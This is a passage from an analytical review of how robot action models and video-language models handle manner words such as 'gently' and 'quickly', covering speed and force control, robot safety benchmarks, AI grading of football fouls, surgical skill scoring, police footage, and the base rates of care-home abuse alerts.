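Manner words are easier to test on robots than on models that only describe video, because researchers can measure a robot's speed and force directly. For example, they can ask a robot to do the same task "slowly" and then "quickly", and compare how fast the arm moves. Most vision-language-action models learn how words relate to movements by imitating recordings of people steering a robot arm, each paired with an instruction.

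### How much a movement reveals about the verb

In *Lost in Reconstruction*, the study of verbs in robot instructions, Li and colleagues used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the verb before − uncertainty after

Li and colleagues measured the classifiers' uncertainty about the correct verb in bits, averaged over recordings held back from training. A classifier that gives the correct verb a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits of uncertainty, and one that gives it 1/2 has 1 bit. Someone who knew only how common each verb was in the recordings would have 2.72 bits of uncertainty.

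| What the classifier received | Information about the verb |
|---|---|
| The arm's movement | 1.260 bits |
| The first and last images | 1.483 bits |
| Both | 1.542 bits |

Subtracting each of the first two rows from the third gives the 0.059 bits that only the movement supplies and the 0.282 bits that only the images supply. The remaining 1.201 bits are available from either. So the movement contains a lot of information about the verb, but nearly all of it is also in the images. With "sweep", for example, either source alone does about as well as both together.

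"Move" and "put" supply a large share of the 0.059 bits, but they also account for 65% of the recordings. "Push," by contrast, appears in only 0.4% of the recordings but supplies about 8% of the information that only the movement contains, presumably because a before-and-after pair can't show whether the robot pushed a can or lifted it.

These figures depend on how good the classifiers are, and a better classifier might extract more information from either source. A second method gave similar results, with movement alone accounting for 8% of the explained variation and images alone for 22%.

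### Turning movements into codes

A language model writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and many robot models therefore need a fixed vocabulary of movements too. At each time step, the command to the arm is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. One common coding method, called a VQ-VAE, replaces the 56 numbers from eight time steps with seven codes, each from a learned list of 256. A decoder turns the codes back into a movement.

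Developers usually choose this vocabulary of movement codes before they introduce any instructions. Training only requires the decoded movement to be numerically close to the original, but numerically close movements can have different meanings. In the study, an ordinary VQ-VAE gave flipping movements the same code as movements from several other kinds of action. Manner may be even easier to lose. A jolt that lasts one time step changes only a few numbers, so codes that smooth it away add little to the error.

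Li and colleagues' method, SALT, also requires a language model to predict the instruction from the codes for a whole recording during training. The language model doesn't change, so only more informative codes can improve its predictions. After training, 98% of one code's uses came from recordings of flipping. A code for "turn" also covered the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same action in other words.

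The researchers trained a small robot model with each set of codes and tested it in simulation on four tasks, with 24 attempts at each. It succeeded in 69 of 96 attempts (71.9%) with SALT and 41 of 96 (42.7%) with the ordinary VQ-VAE. That gap is too large to be sampling error, although it comes from one trained model of each kind.

It is less clear why SALT helped so much. A classifier's score for recovering the verb from the codes rose only from 37.3 to 39.1, compared with 53.0 for the uncompressed movement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how better-organised codes improve performance.

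The study tests only verbs, so it doesn't show whether SALT preserves manner. All four tasks involve putting one object in or on another, so a rough attempt can succeed as well as a gentle one. The people who steered the arm wrote instructions such as "put the corn into the pot". Codes that only have to predict that sentence don't need to distinguish a gentle placement from a violent one, though they might if the instructions contained adverbs.

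### Asking for speed

Some models, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, output their final movements as continuous numbers instead of codes. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether π0.5 responds to "quickly" and "slowly" in 40 simulated tasks.

Of these tasks, 27 have two steps, such as picking up an object and then placing it. The researchers told the robot to do one step quickly and the other slowly, and tried both orders. A successful run passed if the tip of the arm moved faster in the "quickly" step. A robot that ignored "quickly" and "slowly" would pass about half the time, because its usual speeds would fit one order but not the other. π0.5 passed 52.6% of the time.

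However, the model represents "quickly" and "slowly" differently. Lee and colleagues averaged its internal numbers for each word over 30 instructions. Their add-on compares each word of a new instruction with these averages. If it finds a match, it multiplies the size of the arm's next movements by 1.3 for "quickly" or 0.7 for "slowly". A small network estimates when the first step has ended, so that the speed can change for the next one.

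With the add-on, the pass rate rose to 89.7%, while task success hardly changed (92.9%, compared with 93.6% without it). Movements in the "quickly" condition were typically 1.58 times as fast as those in the "slowly" condition. On a real arm, swapping the two words also reversed which step was faster in all three tasks tested. π0.5 is therefore much like the video models that represented a direction but couldn't name it, since it represents the distinction but ordinary training didn't connect that to how the arm moves.

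The add-on also recognised words that the researchers hadn't used to build it. It classified "rapidly" and "swiftly" as fast 98.3% of the time, but "carefully" as slow only 57.9% of the time. The lower figure isn't necessarily a failure, because a careful robot might need a firmer grip or a wider path around a glass, and the add-on controls only speed.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already found a link between a model's internal units for certain words and its movements. They trained a related model, π0-FAST, on 120 recordings of an arm putting a toy seal on a plate at various speeds, with no mention of speed in the instructions. When they artificially activated the units associated with "slow", the model predicted smaller movements, and the effect was stronger than that of adding the word to the instruction.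 Activating the units associated with "fast" made little difference. The arm carried out only the unaltered predictions in this test, so the researchers measured the effect on predicted movements, not on the arm's actual speed.

Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, blame the training recordings, from which models learn a single speed. They re-timed the recordings to vary the speed. For example, merging three 2-cm movements into two 3-cm ones makes the arm 1.5 times as fast. They then trained π0.5 on the results, with the speed stated in the instruction, as in "Perform the task at 1.5x speed."

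| Requested speed | Average steps in a successful run | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 197 | 96.5% |
| 1 | 151 | 96.9% |
| 1.25 | 126 | 97.0% |
| 1.5 | 111 | 96.8% |

A robot moving at exactly 1.5 times the normal speed would take about 101 steps, so the model came fairly close. This shows that a robot can learn to follow requests about speed without new recordings. Force is harder, because a re-timed recording doesn't contain data on how hard the gripper would have squeezed at the new speed.

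Some robot models first predict an image of the scene they are trying to reach. Such an image may show where to put an object, but *RePace* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how quickly to move the object there.

### Why detailed instructions often have no effect

A robot model can often succeed without relying much on its instructions. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions for standard simulated tasks into nine languages. With Chinese instructions, one model still succeeded in 76.0% of attempts on one set of tasks, compared with 98.4% in English. On another set, where several tasks share the same scene, its success fell from 97.9% to 9.8%. The results probably differ because the scene often shows which task to do, and the instruction matters mainly when it doesn't.

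In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by the green end". They collected failed attempts by five models and had a video-language model write advice for each failure. They then repeated each attempt with that advice, and again with its opposite. For three general models, 12.8% of the repeated attempts succeeded with the original advice and 11.8% with the reversed advice. When the attempts were repeated with different random numbers and no advice, 28.2% succeeded. In a check of 50 pieces of advice, 44 matched the actual failure.

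Park and colleagues suspected that the problem was having only one instruction for each recording. During a recording, the robot may approach an object, close its gripper, lift and turn, but the instruction stays "put the carrot on the plate". The model can learn to use those words only to identify the task. The researchers therefore added 272,662 instructions describing what the arm did in each part of a recording.

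The new training made the models much more responsive to directions. The researchers compared each attempt with one given the opposite instruction, such as "up" instead of "down". The arm went further in the requested direction 84% of the time with the training and about 53% of the time without it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of detail. When the instruction specified one end of a carrot or one half of a towel, the retrained models followed it no more often than chance. In another test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of the carrot, and the robot was told to approach from the other side. Every successful attempt went over the barrier instead. Most of the added instructions described directions of movement, and few mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from. Park and colleagues didn't test speed or force, but their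 results suggest that a model won't learn "gently" unless its training instructions cover that kind of detail.

### Grips that look the same

Force adds a problem that better instructions can't solve, because recordings made with cameras alone don't contain it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, use a simulated gripper that shows why. Once its fingers have stopped against a rigid object, the gripping force is approximately:

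force = stiffness × how much further the fingers are trying to close

Stiffness is a setting in the gripper's controller. Suppose a cup stops the fingers one centimetre short of their target position. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, they squeeze with 20 newtons, and at 200 they squeeze with 2. (One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object.) The fingers are in the same place both times, so the two grips could look identical on camera even though one is ten times as strong.

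A soft object would show some of that difference by denting. People can also judge how heavy an object is from how the person lifting it leans, but a robot arm bolted to a table doesn't need to lean. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) concludes that vision-only datasets are generally insufficient for judging whether contact is safe.

Recording force is difficult because people who steer a robot remotely usually can't feel what it touches. For *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate tasks with a handheld gripper fitted with touch sensors. Their model, built on π0, takes the sensor readings as input and outputs a target force along with each target position. A controller moves the gripper a little further if the measured force is below the target and backs it off if the force is above.

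The training included 100 demonstrations of "soft" handling of a USB plug and 100 of "hard" handling. The table gives the measured force in newtons for the paper's model and for ordinary π0, which had no touch sensing. An asterisk marks words that were not in the training instructions for force.

| Task and instruction | With touch and force | Ordinary π0 |
|---|---|---|
| USB plug, "softly" | 0.51 | 2.41 |
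| USB plug, "gently"* | 0.75 | 2.35 |
| USB plug, "firmly"* | 1.98 | 2.72 |
| USB plug, "hard" | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| USB plug, "harder"* | 2.94 | 2.29 |
| Charger, "softly" | 4.68 | 6.61 |
| Charger, "hard" | 9.13 | 5.69 |

These are some of the clearest results on manner words. The model had no demonstrations of "gently", but when given that word it used a force between those it used for "softly" and "hard". On the charger, where the demonstrations included no words about force, it used about twice as much force for "hard" as for "softly". Ordinary π0 pushed harder on the charger when told "softly" than when told "hard".

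But the absolute forces carried over poorly. The model applied 4.68 newtons to the charger when told "softly", almost twice the force it applied to the USB plug when told "hard". Different plugs may need different forces, but someone who needed a robot to stay below a fixed limit couldn't rely on the word alone. The model also completed the USB task only 35% of the time, compared with 5% for π0.

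Touch and force control also helped when the instruction didn't mention force. Huang and colleagues asked robots to lift objects without visibly deforming them. On two fragile objects absent from training, their model succeeded in all ten attempts with a blueberry and nine of ten with a paper box, while π0 failed every time. Another version of the model could reason in words about its touch readings. It had learned to wipe a whiteboard, and when pressing with 3.5 newtons failed to remove chalk from a blackboard, it increased the force to 6.7 newtons. It succeeded in 80% of blackboard attempts, compared with 15% for the version without this reasoning.

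### Touch sensing or force targets

π0 lacked both touch input and force targets, so the comparison with it doesn't show which addition mattered. Wu and colleagues tested the two separately in simulation. They replayed recordings with the gripper at full force and at 10% force, adding "firmly" or "tightly" to the full-force instructions and "gently" or "softly" to the others. They then trained different versions of a model on these recordings.

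| Version of the model | Average grip, "firmly" | Average grip, "gently" | Success, "firmly" | Success, "gently" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch input only | 2.9 N | 2.0 N | 40% | 1% |
| Force targets only | 30.4 N | 3.1 N | 82% | 45% |
| Both | 32.4 N | 3.7 N | 86% | 52% |

The robot's ability to distinguish "gently" from "firmly" came mostly from training on force targets. A version trained with force targets but no touch input clearly distinguished the words. Wu and colleagues emphasise a different version, also without touch input, which gripped at 34.6 newtons when told "gently" and 35.8 when told "firmly". But the recordings for that version contained only commands to open or close the gripper, so it had no examples of intermediate commands to learn from.

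The sensors were still needed to supply the forces used as training targets and to let the controller correct the grip. Giving the model their readings as well improved success modestly.

Objects also often slipped at 10% force, and success fell from 86% with "firmly" to 52% with "gently". A setting of 25% gave an average grip of 8.5 newtons and 79% success. Rewarding only success would therefore push the robot towards a harder grip.

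New words worked less well here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The robot gripped at 14.5 newtons for "lightly" and 18.1 for "forcefully", compared with 3.7 for "gently" and 32.4 for "firmly". Wu and colleagues describe these intermediate forces as consistent with the words' meanings. That description is generous, since "forcefully" produced little more than half the force of "firmly".

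*VisForce* (2026) describes another way to give a model information about force. Its system draws the measured and desired forces onto camera images at the robot's fingertips, so that a model built for images can use them. Sound could also provide information about force, although neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues gave their models any audio. A microphone could pick up a hard knock between two video frames, but a steady squeeze may make no noise.

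### Safety tests that measure how a robot acts

Some robot safety tests examine only the choice of action. In IS-Bench, for example, a model has to spot household dangers and add precautions to its plan. *SafeStage* (2026) contrasts such tests with newer ones that examine what the robot does. SafeManip checks simulated runs against rules such as releasing an object safely, and OopsieVerse calculates mechanical, heat and liquid damage to objects.

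Tests of the newer kind are no longer rare, but few grade how bad the robot's conduct was. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 approaches to safety evaluation, including its own. According to their public descriptions, only four measure severity on a continuous scale. The others either give a simple verdict or have descriptions that don't specify.

*SafeVLA-Bench* applies up to eight rules to a simulated run. A robot breaks one if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object it is carrying tilts more than 15 degrees, or it moves a bystander object more than 5 mm. Rules apply only where they make sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. For force, the severity score is:

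severity = (peak force − 200) ÷ 200, with a maximum of 1

A peak force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. This score is closer to a measure of manner than the *RoboGrade* score is.

Fan and colleagues found that robots often complete tasks unsafely. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tabletop tasks, yet each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, each model broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. Training π0.5 to prefer runs that the benchmark had labelled safe raised its share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

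Still, the 200-newton force limit is far too high to test gentleness. Wu and colleagues' robot gripped at 3.7 newtons when told "gently" and 32.4 when told "firmly", with brief peaks that averaged 62.7 for "firmly". All of these would pass. Smoothness doesn't affect the safety score, although the software records it. Fan and colleagues took the limit from a standard on contact between robots and people, but their simulated scenes contain no people.

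Two other benchmarks cover situations closer to care. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks in which the robot works beside a simulated person. *MANIGUARD* (2026) covers six families of contact-heavy household tasks and defines safety separately from success. Neither appears to test whether a robot obeys a word such as "gently". Wu and colleagues' benchmark does, and it measures both average grip and the brief peaks an average would hide, but its robot handles only objects.

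## Models as judges of people: fouls, surgery and policing

A robot can record the forces it applies, but video is usually the only record of the force a footballer, surgeon or police officer uses. Anyone judging their conduct must infer the force from the video and then decide whether it was excessive. Football offers the best evidence on whether models can do this, because its rules explicitly grade how a player makes a challenge, and referees have labelled thousands of filmed challenges.

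### What a card measures

The FA's *Fouls and Misconduct* gives the text of Law 12 for the 2026/27 season. A player commits a foul by tackling, pushing, tripping, charging, kicking, striking or jumping at an opponent in a manner that the referee considers careless, reckless or using excessive force.

| Grade | Definition | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | The player challenges with "a lack of attention or consideration", or takes no precautions | None |
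| Reckless | The player "acts with disregard to the danger to, or consequences for, an opponent" | Yellow |
| Using excessive force | The player "exceeds the necessary use of force", puts an opponent's safety at risk, or both | Red |

Three sliding tackles can bring three different penalties purely because of how the players made them. According to *Laws of the Game 2026/27*, published by The IFAB, the sport's rule-making body, phrases such as "reckless challenge" express that unsafe play is unacceptable.

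The grades depend on different evidence. Excessive force and danger are often visible in the speed of a lunge or the way a leg bends. Carelessness is partly about attention, and film may not show whether someone was paying attention, as with Finney and the bath tap.

Referees also give cards for reasons unrelated to how an action is done. Holding an opponent is a foul however gently the player does it, and if it denies the opponent an obvious chance to score, the referee must send the player off. A light tug on a shirt can earn a red card, while a much rougher push in midfield earns a yellow. A model that learns to predict cards may be relying partly on where the foul happens relative to the goal.

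### Grading fouls from video

Jan Held and colleagues introduced the main dataset, SoccerNet-MVFoul, in *VARS* (2023). It contains 3,901 incidents from match broadcasts, each filmed from two to four angles. Professional referees labelled the type of foul, such as a tackle or an elbow, and its severity: no offence, a foul without a card, a yellow card or a red card.

Held, Cioppa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on these labels in *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football*. The network receives 16 frames from each camera, covering about one second around the contact, so a kick is unlikely to fall between frames. Many general models get only one frame per second. The network graded severity correctly 46% of the time, and its balanced accuracy was 34%, where chance is 25%.

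Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because most fouls don't earn a card. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (Jacobus, Sait and colleagues, 2026) gives label counts for the 2,916 training incidents. Excluding borderline grades, 57% are fouls without a card, 28% are yellow-card fouls, 13% are not fouls and 1% are red-card fouls. A system that always answered "foul, no card" would be right about 57% of the time on incidents with that mix, and would beat the network without using the video.

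*X-VARS* (Held, Itani and colleagues, 2024) presents a video-language model that grades a foul and explains its decision in words. It scored higher, grading severity correctly 62% of the time, but the same comparison weakens this result, since its balanced accuracy was only 35%.

Researchers then competed to do better. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025) ranks 24 teams by the average of their balanced accuracies on foul type and severity. The table gives the severity results alone for some entries.

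| Entry | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UniBW Munich VIS, the 2025 winner | 38.9% | 56.1% |
| WJB, the 2024 winner | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| yeyee | 47.1% | 55.9% |
| Organisers' baseline | 47.5% | 34.5% |
| soccer_mamba | 54.8% | 34.1% |

The entry with the highest plain accuracy has one of the lower balanced accuracies, and the overall winner gets most of the incidents wrong. A system can win with that many errors by recognising the rare grades, even if it misjudges many ordinary fouls.

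The rise in balanced accuracy from about 34% to 56% may depend on very few clips. The published percentages imply that the test had 221 incidents. If red cards were as rare in the test as in the training data, it included only two or three. Each grade contributes a quarter of balanced accuracy, so with two red-card clips, recognising both instead of neither would add 25 percentage points. The test may have contained more red cards, but Giancola and colleagues don't give the number. Without it, readers can't tell whether these systems have learned to recognise dangerous tackles in general.

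### How far referees agree

A model's score also depends on how consistent the labels are. Held, Cioppa and colleagues asked 15 certified referees and 15 amateur or club players to grade 77 of the incidents. Both groups watched five-second clips from three angles, which they could replay, slow down or step through frame by frame.

| | Severity matches the label | Type of foul matches the label |
|---|---|---|
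| Referees | 60% | 70% |
| Players | 58% | 75% |
| Trained network | 51% | 60% |

The network came within nine percentage points of the referees on severity, although it had only one second of video from each angle. The referees matched the labels no more often than the players did, at least in these small groups. They matched them 60% of the time, which is close to the rate at which elite referees agreed with an expert panel in the study by Spitz and colleagues.

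The referees also disagreed with one another. Their average kappa for severity was 0.21, and the players' was 0.22. The seven referees who worked in their country's top league all gave the same grade on only 16% of the incidents and split three ways on 28%. The eight less senior referees were unanimous on 2% and split three ways on 38%.

In one incident, the defender played the ball but also caught the opponent. Some referees saw no foul, some gave a foul without a card, and others gave a yellow card. The disagreement seems to have been about the rule as much as the movement, since some thought playing the ball was enough to excuse the contact. In another case, from *X-VARS*, the referees described the movement itself differently. One judged the contact to be low in intensity and gave no card, while another judged the tackle to be fast and reckless and gave a yellow.

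Officials in other sports have similar trouble. *Reliability agreement in foul and penalty judgements between officials*, a study of the Swedish hockey league, found that officials agreed much better on which offence a player had committed (kappa 0.63) than on the penalty (0.35). *High tackle headache* found fair to moderate agreement among rugby referees judging high tackles, even though the height of a tackle is simpler to judge than recklessness.

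This limits what a model can sensibly achieve on SoccerNet-MVFoul. If a typical referee matches the labels 60% of the time, a model that judged like one would score about 60%. A much higher score would mean that the model had learned the labelers' habits or that something else had raised its score.

Low agreement doesn't make severity a matter of taste, because referees may agree about extreme cases and split on the many in between. A kappa averaged over all cases can't show this. A better test would collect ten or more judgements of each incident and score models separately on the incidents where nearly everyone agreed. This would distinguish a clear failure, such as missing an obvious red card, from a minority judgement on a borderline tackle.

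### Giving a general model the rulebook

General models have an advantage over trained classifiers because their training text includes the rules. *SoccerRef-Agents* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. Its benchmark, SoccerRefBench, has 1,218 written questions, mostly from referee exams, and 600 clips from SoccerNet-MVFoul. For each clip, the model chooses one of the four severity grades.

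| | Written questions | Severity from video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 37.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.9% | 23.5% |

Chance on the clips is 25%, so three of the five models did no better than guessing. GPT-4o answered more than three-quarters of the written questions correctly, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain its low score of 37.7% on the clips. Even that score is hard to interpret, because Meng and colleagues don't report how many clips have each grade. If "foul, no card" was the most common answer, a model could beat 25% just by giving it more often.

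They then built a system that looks up the rules. One model watches the clip and describes the players' actions, the point of contact and the intensity. The software uses this description to search the Laws of the Game and a collection of 184 well-known incidents. Separate components summarise the relevant rules, the similar cases and the importance of the match, and a final component chooses the grade.

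The full system scored 40.2% on the clips, compared with 42.5% without the rules and 39.2% without the past cases. Supplying the rules didn't help, and may have done slight harm. Meng and colleagues suggest that rigid rule-following is too restrictive for real incidents and that precedents are a better guide. But the differences are only 14 and 6 clips out of 600, which could easily be chance.

The system's design suggests another reason why rules would add little. The software searches the rulebook using the first model's description, so that model still has to perceive the force of a challenge for the search to find the right rules. If it describes a violent lunge as "a challenge of moderate intensity", the search will find rules about moderate challenges, and the later components will reason correctly from a false premise.

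Models score higher when the answers give the type of foul as well as its severity. One category of SoccerBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about football, covers both. *TreeSoc* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores in this category of 59.7% for GPT-4o and 67% for its own system, which uses a specialised foul classifier. GPT-4o scores 22 points higher here than on severity alone. Some of that gap may come from wrong options that name the wrong type of foul, since a model can reject "elbowing" without judging how hard anyone was hit.

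The newest results are much better overall. *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results* (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 500 questions in 14 categories, one of which covers fouls. The best system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 98% correctly. The paper doesn't give a separate score for fouls, but if the categories were equally large, about 36 questions concerned them. Even if all ten mistakes were on those questions, the system got about 26 right, or about 72%.

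That is well above the older general models, and also above the 60% rate at which referees matched the severity labels. But it doesn't show that the system judges fouls better than referees do. The four answer options may again have differed in the type of foul, and for ambiguous questions the system also compared the clip with reference cases from a database, while the referees had only the clip. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from perceiving force would require testing the same system on severity alone, with the type of foul held constant and the database switched off.

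### Finding similar fouls

A model could help a referee by finding past fouls that resemble the one under review, without giving a verdict itself. Jacobus and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by giving a model a clip of a foul and having it rank 2,916 earlier incidents by similarity. A good precedent has to match the foul's physical mechanics, severity and tactical context. Two tackles may look almost identical, but one is not a good precedent for the other if only one stopped a clear chance to score.

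The best model without special training, InternVideo2-1B, ranked a verified precedent in its top ten for 4.6% of 693 fouls, compared with 1.35% for random ranking. Training another model on the foul labels raised its rate only from 3.3% to 3.75%.

These very low scores may be due in large part to an incomplete answer key. An annotator reviewed only about five candidates for each foul and approved four on average. The other 2,900 or so incidents count as wrong, even if some are excellent matches. If a common type of tackle had 100 good precedents in the collection, a random top ten would contain at least one about 29% of the time, but the scoring would usually miss it. The 4.6% therefore shows that models rarely find the precedents the annotator approved, but not how often a referee would find their suggestions useful.

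The researchers avoided this problem in another test by using the original labels, which cover nearly every incident. They measured how well the models ranked fouls that matched in type, then in type and offence label, then in type, offence label and severity. InternVideo2-1B's score (mean average precision over its top ten results) fell from 23.1 to 18.3 to 7.4. Jacobus and colleagues conclude that the models are better at matching broad categories than at distinguishing finer details.

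That conclusion is probably too strong. Stricter matches are rarer, so the score for random ranking also fell, from 13.5 to 11.0 to 4.8. The model was 1.7 times as good as random on type alone and 1.5 times as good when severity had to match, so it kept most of its advantage. But it could keep some advantage just by matching the type of foul, so even the 1.5 figure is weak evidence that it perceived severity.

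Human judgements of similarity were no more consistent than the severity grades. A second annotator reviewed 502 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 67%, for a kappa of 0.24.

### Surgeons' handling of tissue

Surgeons also grade one another on how they operate. Martin and colleagues' 1997 scale for trainees, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skill, includes an item called "respect for tissue". A trainee who often uses unnecessary force or causes damage gets 1 out of 5, and one who consistently handles tissue well, with minimal damage, gets 5. Goh and colleagues' 2012 scale for robotic surgery has a similar item for sensitivity to force.

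Surgery has some advantages over football as a test. The camera is close to the work, soft tissue visibly stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and a surgical robot can record exactly how its instruments move. Graders also assess the handling separately from the result, so neat stitches don't guarantee a good mark for "respect for tissue".

JIGSAWS, a widely used public dataset that Gao and colleagues released in 2014, contains recordings of eight surgeons using a robot to suture, tie knots and pass needles through practice materials. An expert scored each performance from 1 to 5 on six items, including respect for tissue. Researchers often train models to predict the total score, which runs from 6 to 30.

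A good prediction of the total score is weak evidence that a model perceives gentleness. Skilled surgeons tend to work quickly, smoothly and with few wasted movements as well as gently, so a model can estimate the total from their speed and the path of their instruments. Suppose a surgeon scores 5 on five items but only 1 for respect for tissue, for a total of 26. A model that did not assess tissue handling and gave that item a 5 as well would predict 30. It would be off by only four points on a 24-point range, despite missing the rough handling that would worry a patient.

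To test gentleness, researchers would have to report the tissue item separately and include surgeons who are fast but rough, or slow but gentle. Practice materials also limit the test because they don't bleed or bruise. The recordings of the instruments' movement don't include contact force, so a model has to infer it from how the material deforms, as a human grader does.

### What police footage can settle

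Studies of police body-camera footage, *EgoPolice* (July 2026) and *From Weapons to Events* (November 2026), mostly test whether models can identify what happened. A correct account of events doesn't settle whether the force was excessive. A model could correctly report that an officer pushed a man to the ground and still be unable to judge whether the push was too hard or should have happened at all.

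Whether a police officer's use of force is lawful depends on more than the movement itself. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done. Relevant facts include how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or trying to escape. The same push may be lawful against someone reaching for a weapon but unlawful against someone in handcuffs.

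This standard differs from the one in Finney's trial. The officer's motives don't matter under *Graham*, so a model wouldn't have to infer malice or good intentions from a video. It would have to work out what the officer could see and hear at that moment. Some of that is in the recording, which may include a shouted warning or a radio message about a gun. But the officer may also have learned something before the recording started or seen something outside the frame.

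Body cameras are also badly placed for judging force. A camera on an officer's chest points at the other person, so the officer's hands and knees are often out of view. In a struggle the picture shakes, and the two bodies may cover the lens. Video from a bystander's phone or a second officer's camera might show the force much better. Football referees have several angles on each foul and still disagree, so a model with one shaky view should often answer that it can't tell.

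A model can still be useful just by recognising what happened. A police department with thousands of hours of video could use one to find every recording in which an officer uses force, then have people review those. The model would only have to recognise a push or a takedown, and the reviewers would judge how it was done. If the department had the model look only for "excessive" force, it would be relying on the model for that harder judgement, and could miss many of the recordings it most needed to review.

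### Flagging rough handling

The same choice arises in care homes, slaughterhouses and farms, where cameras may record far more than anyone can watch. Few, if any, public trials seem to report both how many rough acts a video-language model catches there and how many false alarms it raises. A developer's statement that a system "detects abuse" is of little use without both numbers and the frequency of rough handling in the test footage.

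A calculation with assumed rates shows why. Suppose a care home films carers turning patients 10,000 times, and 10 of those turns are rough. The model catches 34% of the rough turns and wrongly flags 7% of the gentle ones. These rates roughly match Claude Opus 5.5's results for severe harm in robot videos, but nobody has shown that they apply to carers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
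| Rough turns | 3.4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Gentle turns | 699 | 9,291 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 703 | about 9,297 | 10,000 |

The model raises about 700 alerts, and only about three concern rough handling. Fewer than one alert in 200 is correct, so a manager who receives one should think the carer was probably gentle.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common rough handling is. If 200 of the 10,000 turns were rough, the same model would catch 68 of them and raise 686 false alarms, so about one alert in 11 would be correct. A test set with 5,000 rough turns and 5,000 gentle ones would make the model look even better, because 83% of its alerts would be correct.

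### The case for a filter, and the objections

A model this unreliable could still help if its only job was to choose which clips people review. If a reviewer needs one minute per clip, watching all 10,000 turns would take 167 hours, and watching the 703 flagged ones would take under 12. The flagged turns would include about three rough ones, while a random sample of 703 would include fewer than one on average. If the care home has only 12 hours for review, reviewers would see about five times as many rough turns by watching the flagged clips as by watching a random sample.

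The developer could also lower the threshold for an alert. If the model then caught 80% of rough turns and flagged 30% of gentle ones (again, assumed rates), reviewers would find eight of the ten rough turns among about 3,000 alerts, which would take 50 hours to watch. A care home might reasonably prefer this, since missing a rough turn is usually worse than watching a gentle one.

Privacy is another reason to filter. The recordings show people being washed and changed, and it is better for a reviewer to watch 700 of these clips than 10,000. Cameras in bedrooms would still be a serious intrusion, and people with dementia may be unable to consent to them.

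Held, Cioppa and colleagues propose a similar division of labour in football, where their network would alert the referee to a probable mistake and the referee would make the decision. They argue that it would be most useful in amateur football, which can't afford a second team of officials. Germany had about 50,000 active referees in 2020/21 for roughly 90,000 matches each weekend. The network takes 0.12 seconds to grade an incident, while the referees in their study took 38 seconds on average.

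The main danger is that people treat an absence of alerts as evidence of good care. In the first example, more than six of the ten rough turns never reach a reviewer. A home that replaced its random checks or staff supervision with the filter could catch less than before. It should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged turns, which would also show what the model tends to miss. The sample would have to be large, because only about one unflagged turn in 1,400 is rough.

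Repeated filming helps less than it might seem to. If the model's mistakes were independent, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 20 filmed turns by a carer who was rough every time. But it would also flag at least one of 20 gentle turns about 77% of the time, so a single alert is weak evidence that a carer is rough. The number of alerts would be more informative, because the rough carer would get about seven and a gentle one would get one or two. However, the mistakes probably aren't independent. If the model misses a hard grip because a blanket covers the carer's hands, it may miss the same grip every day.

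Some staff may also get more false alarms than others. A carer who looks after heavier patients has to push harder, and a patient with stiff limbs or sudden spasms may move abruptly however gently the carer works. These carers could face far more reviews than their colleagues, and a manager who counted alerts might conclude that they were rough. A fair comparison would have to account for which patients each carer handles.

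Human review won't correct all of the model's mistakes. A reviewer who finds three rough turns in 700 alerts will get used to dismissing alerts and may dismiss a correct one. Replaying a clip in slow motion to check for a jerk can make the same act look worse. And if reviewers agree no better than the football referees did, the outcome will depend on who is on duty. At least two people should independently judge any clip that could lead to a carer losing their job.

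A persuasive explanation from the model could make this worse. In the *X-VARS* study, 20 referees rated explanations of decisions from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The model's explanations averaged 3.8 and the human referees' 4.0, even though the model's balanced accuracy on severity was only 35%. A care-home reviewer who reads a fluent account of why a turn was rough may look for confirmation instead of judging the video independently. It would be safer to mix flagged clips with unflagged ones and show the explanation only after the reviewer has judged the clip.
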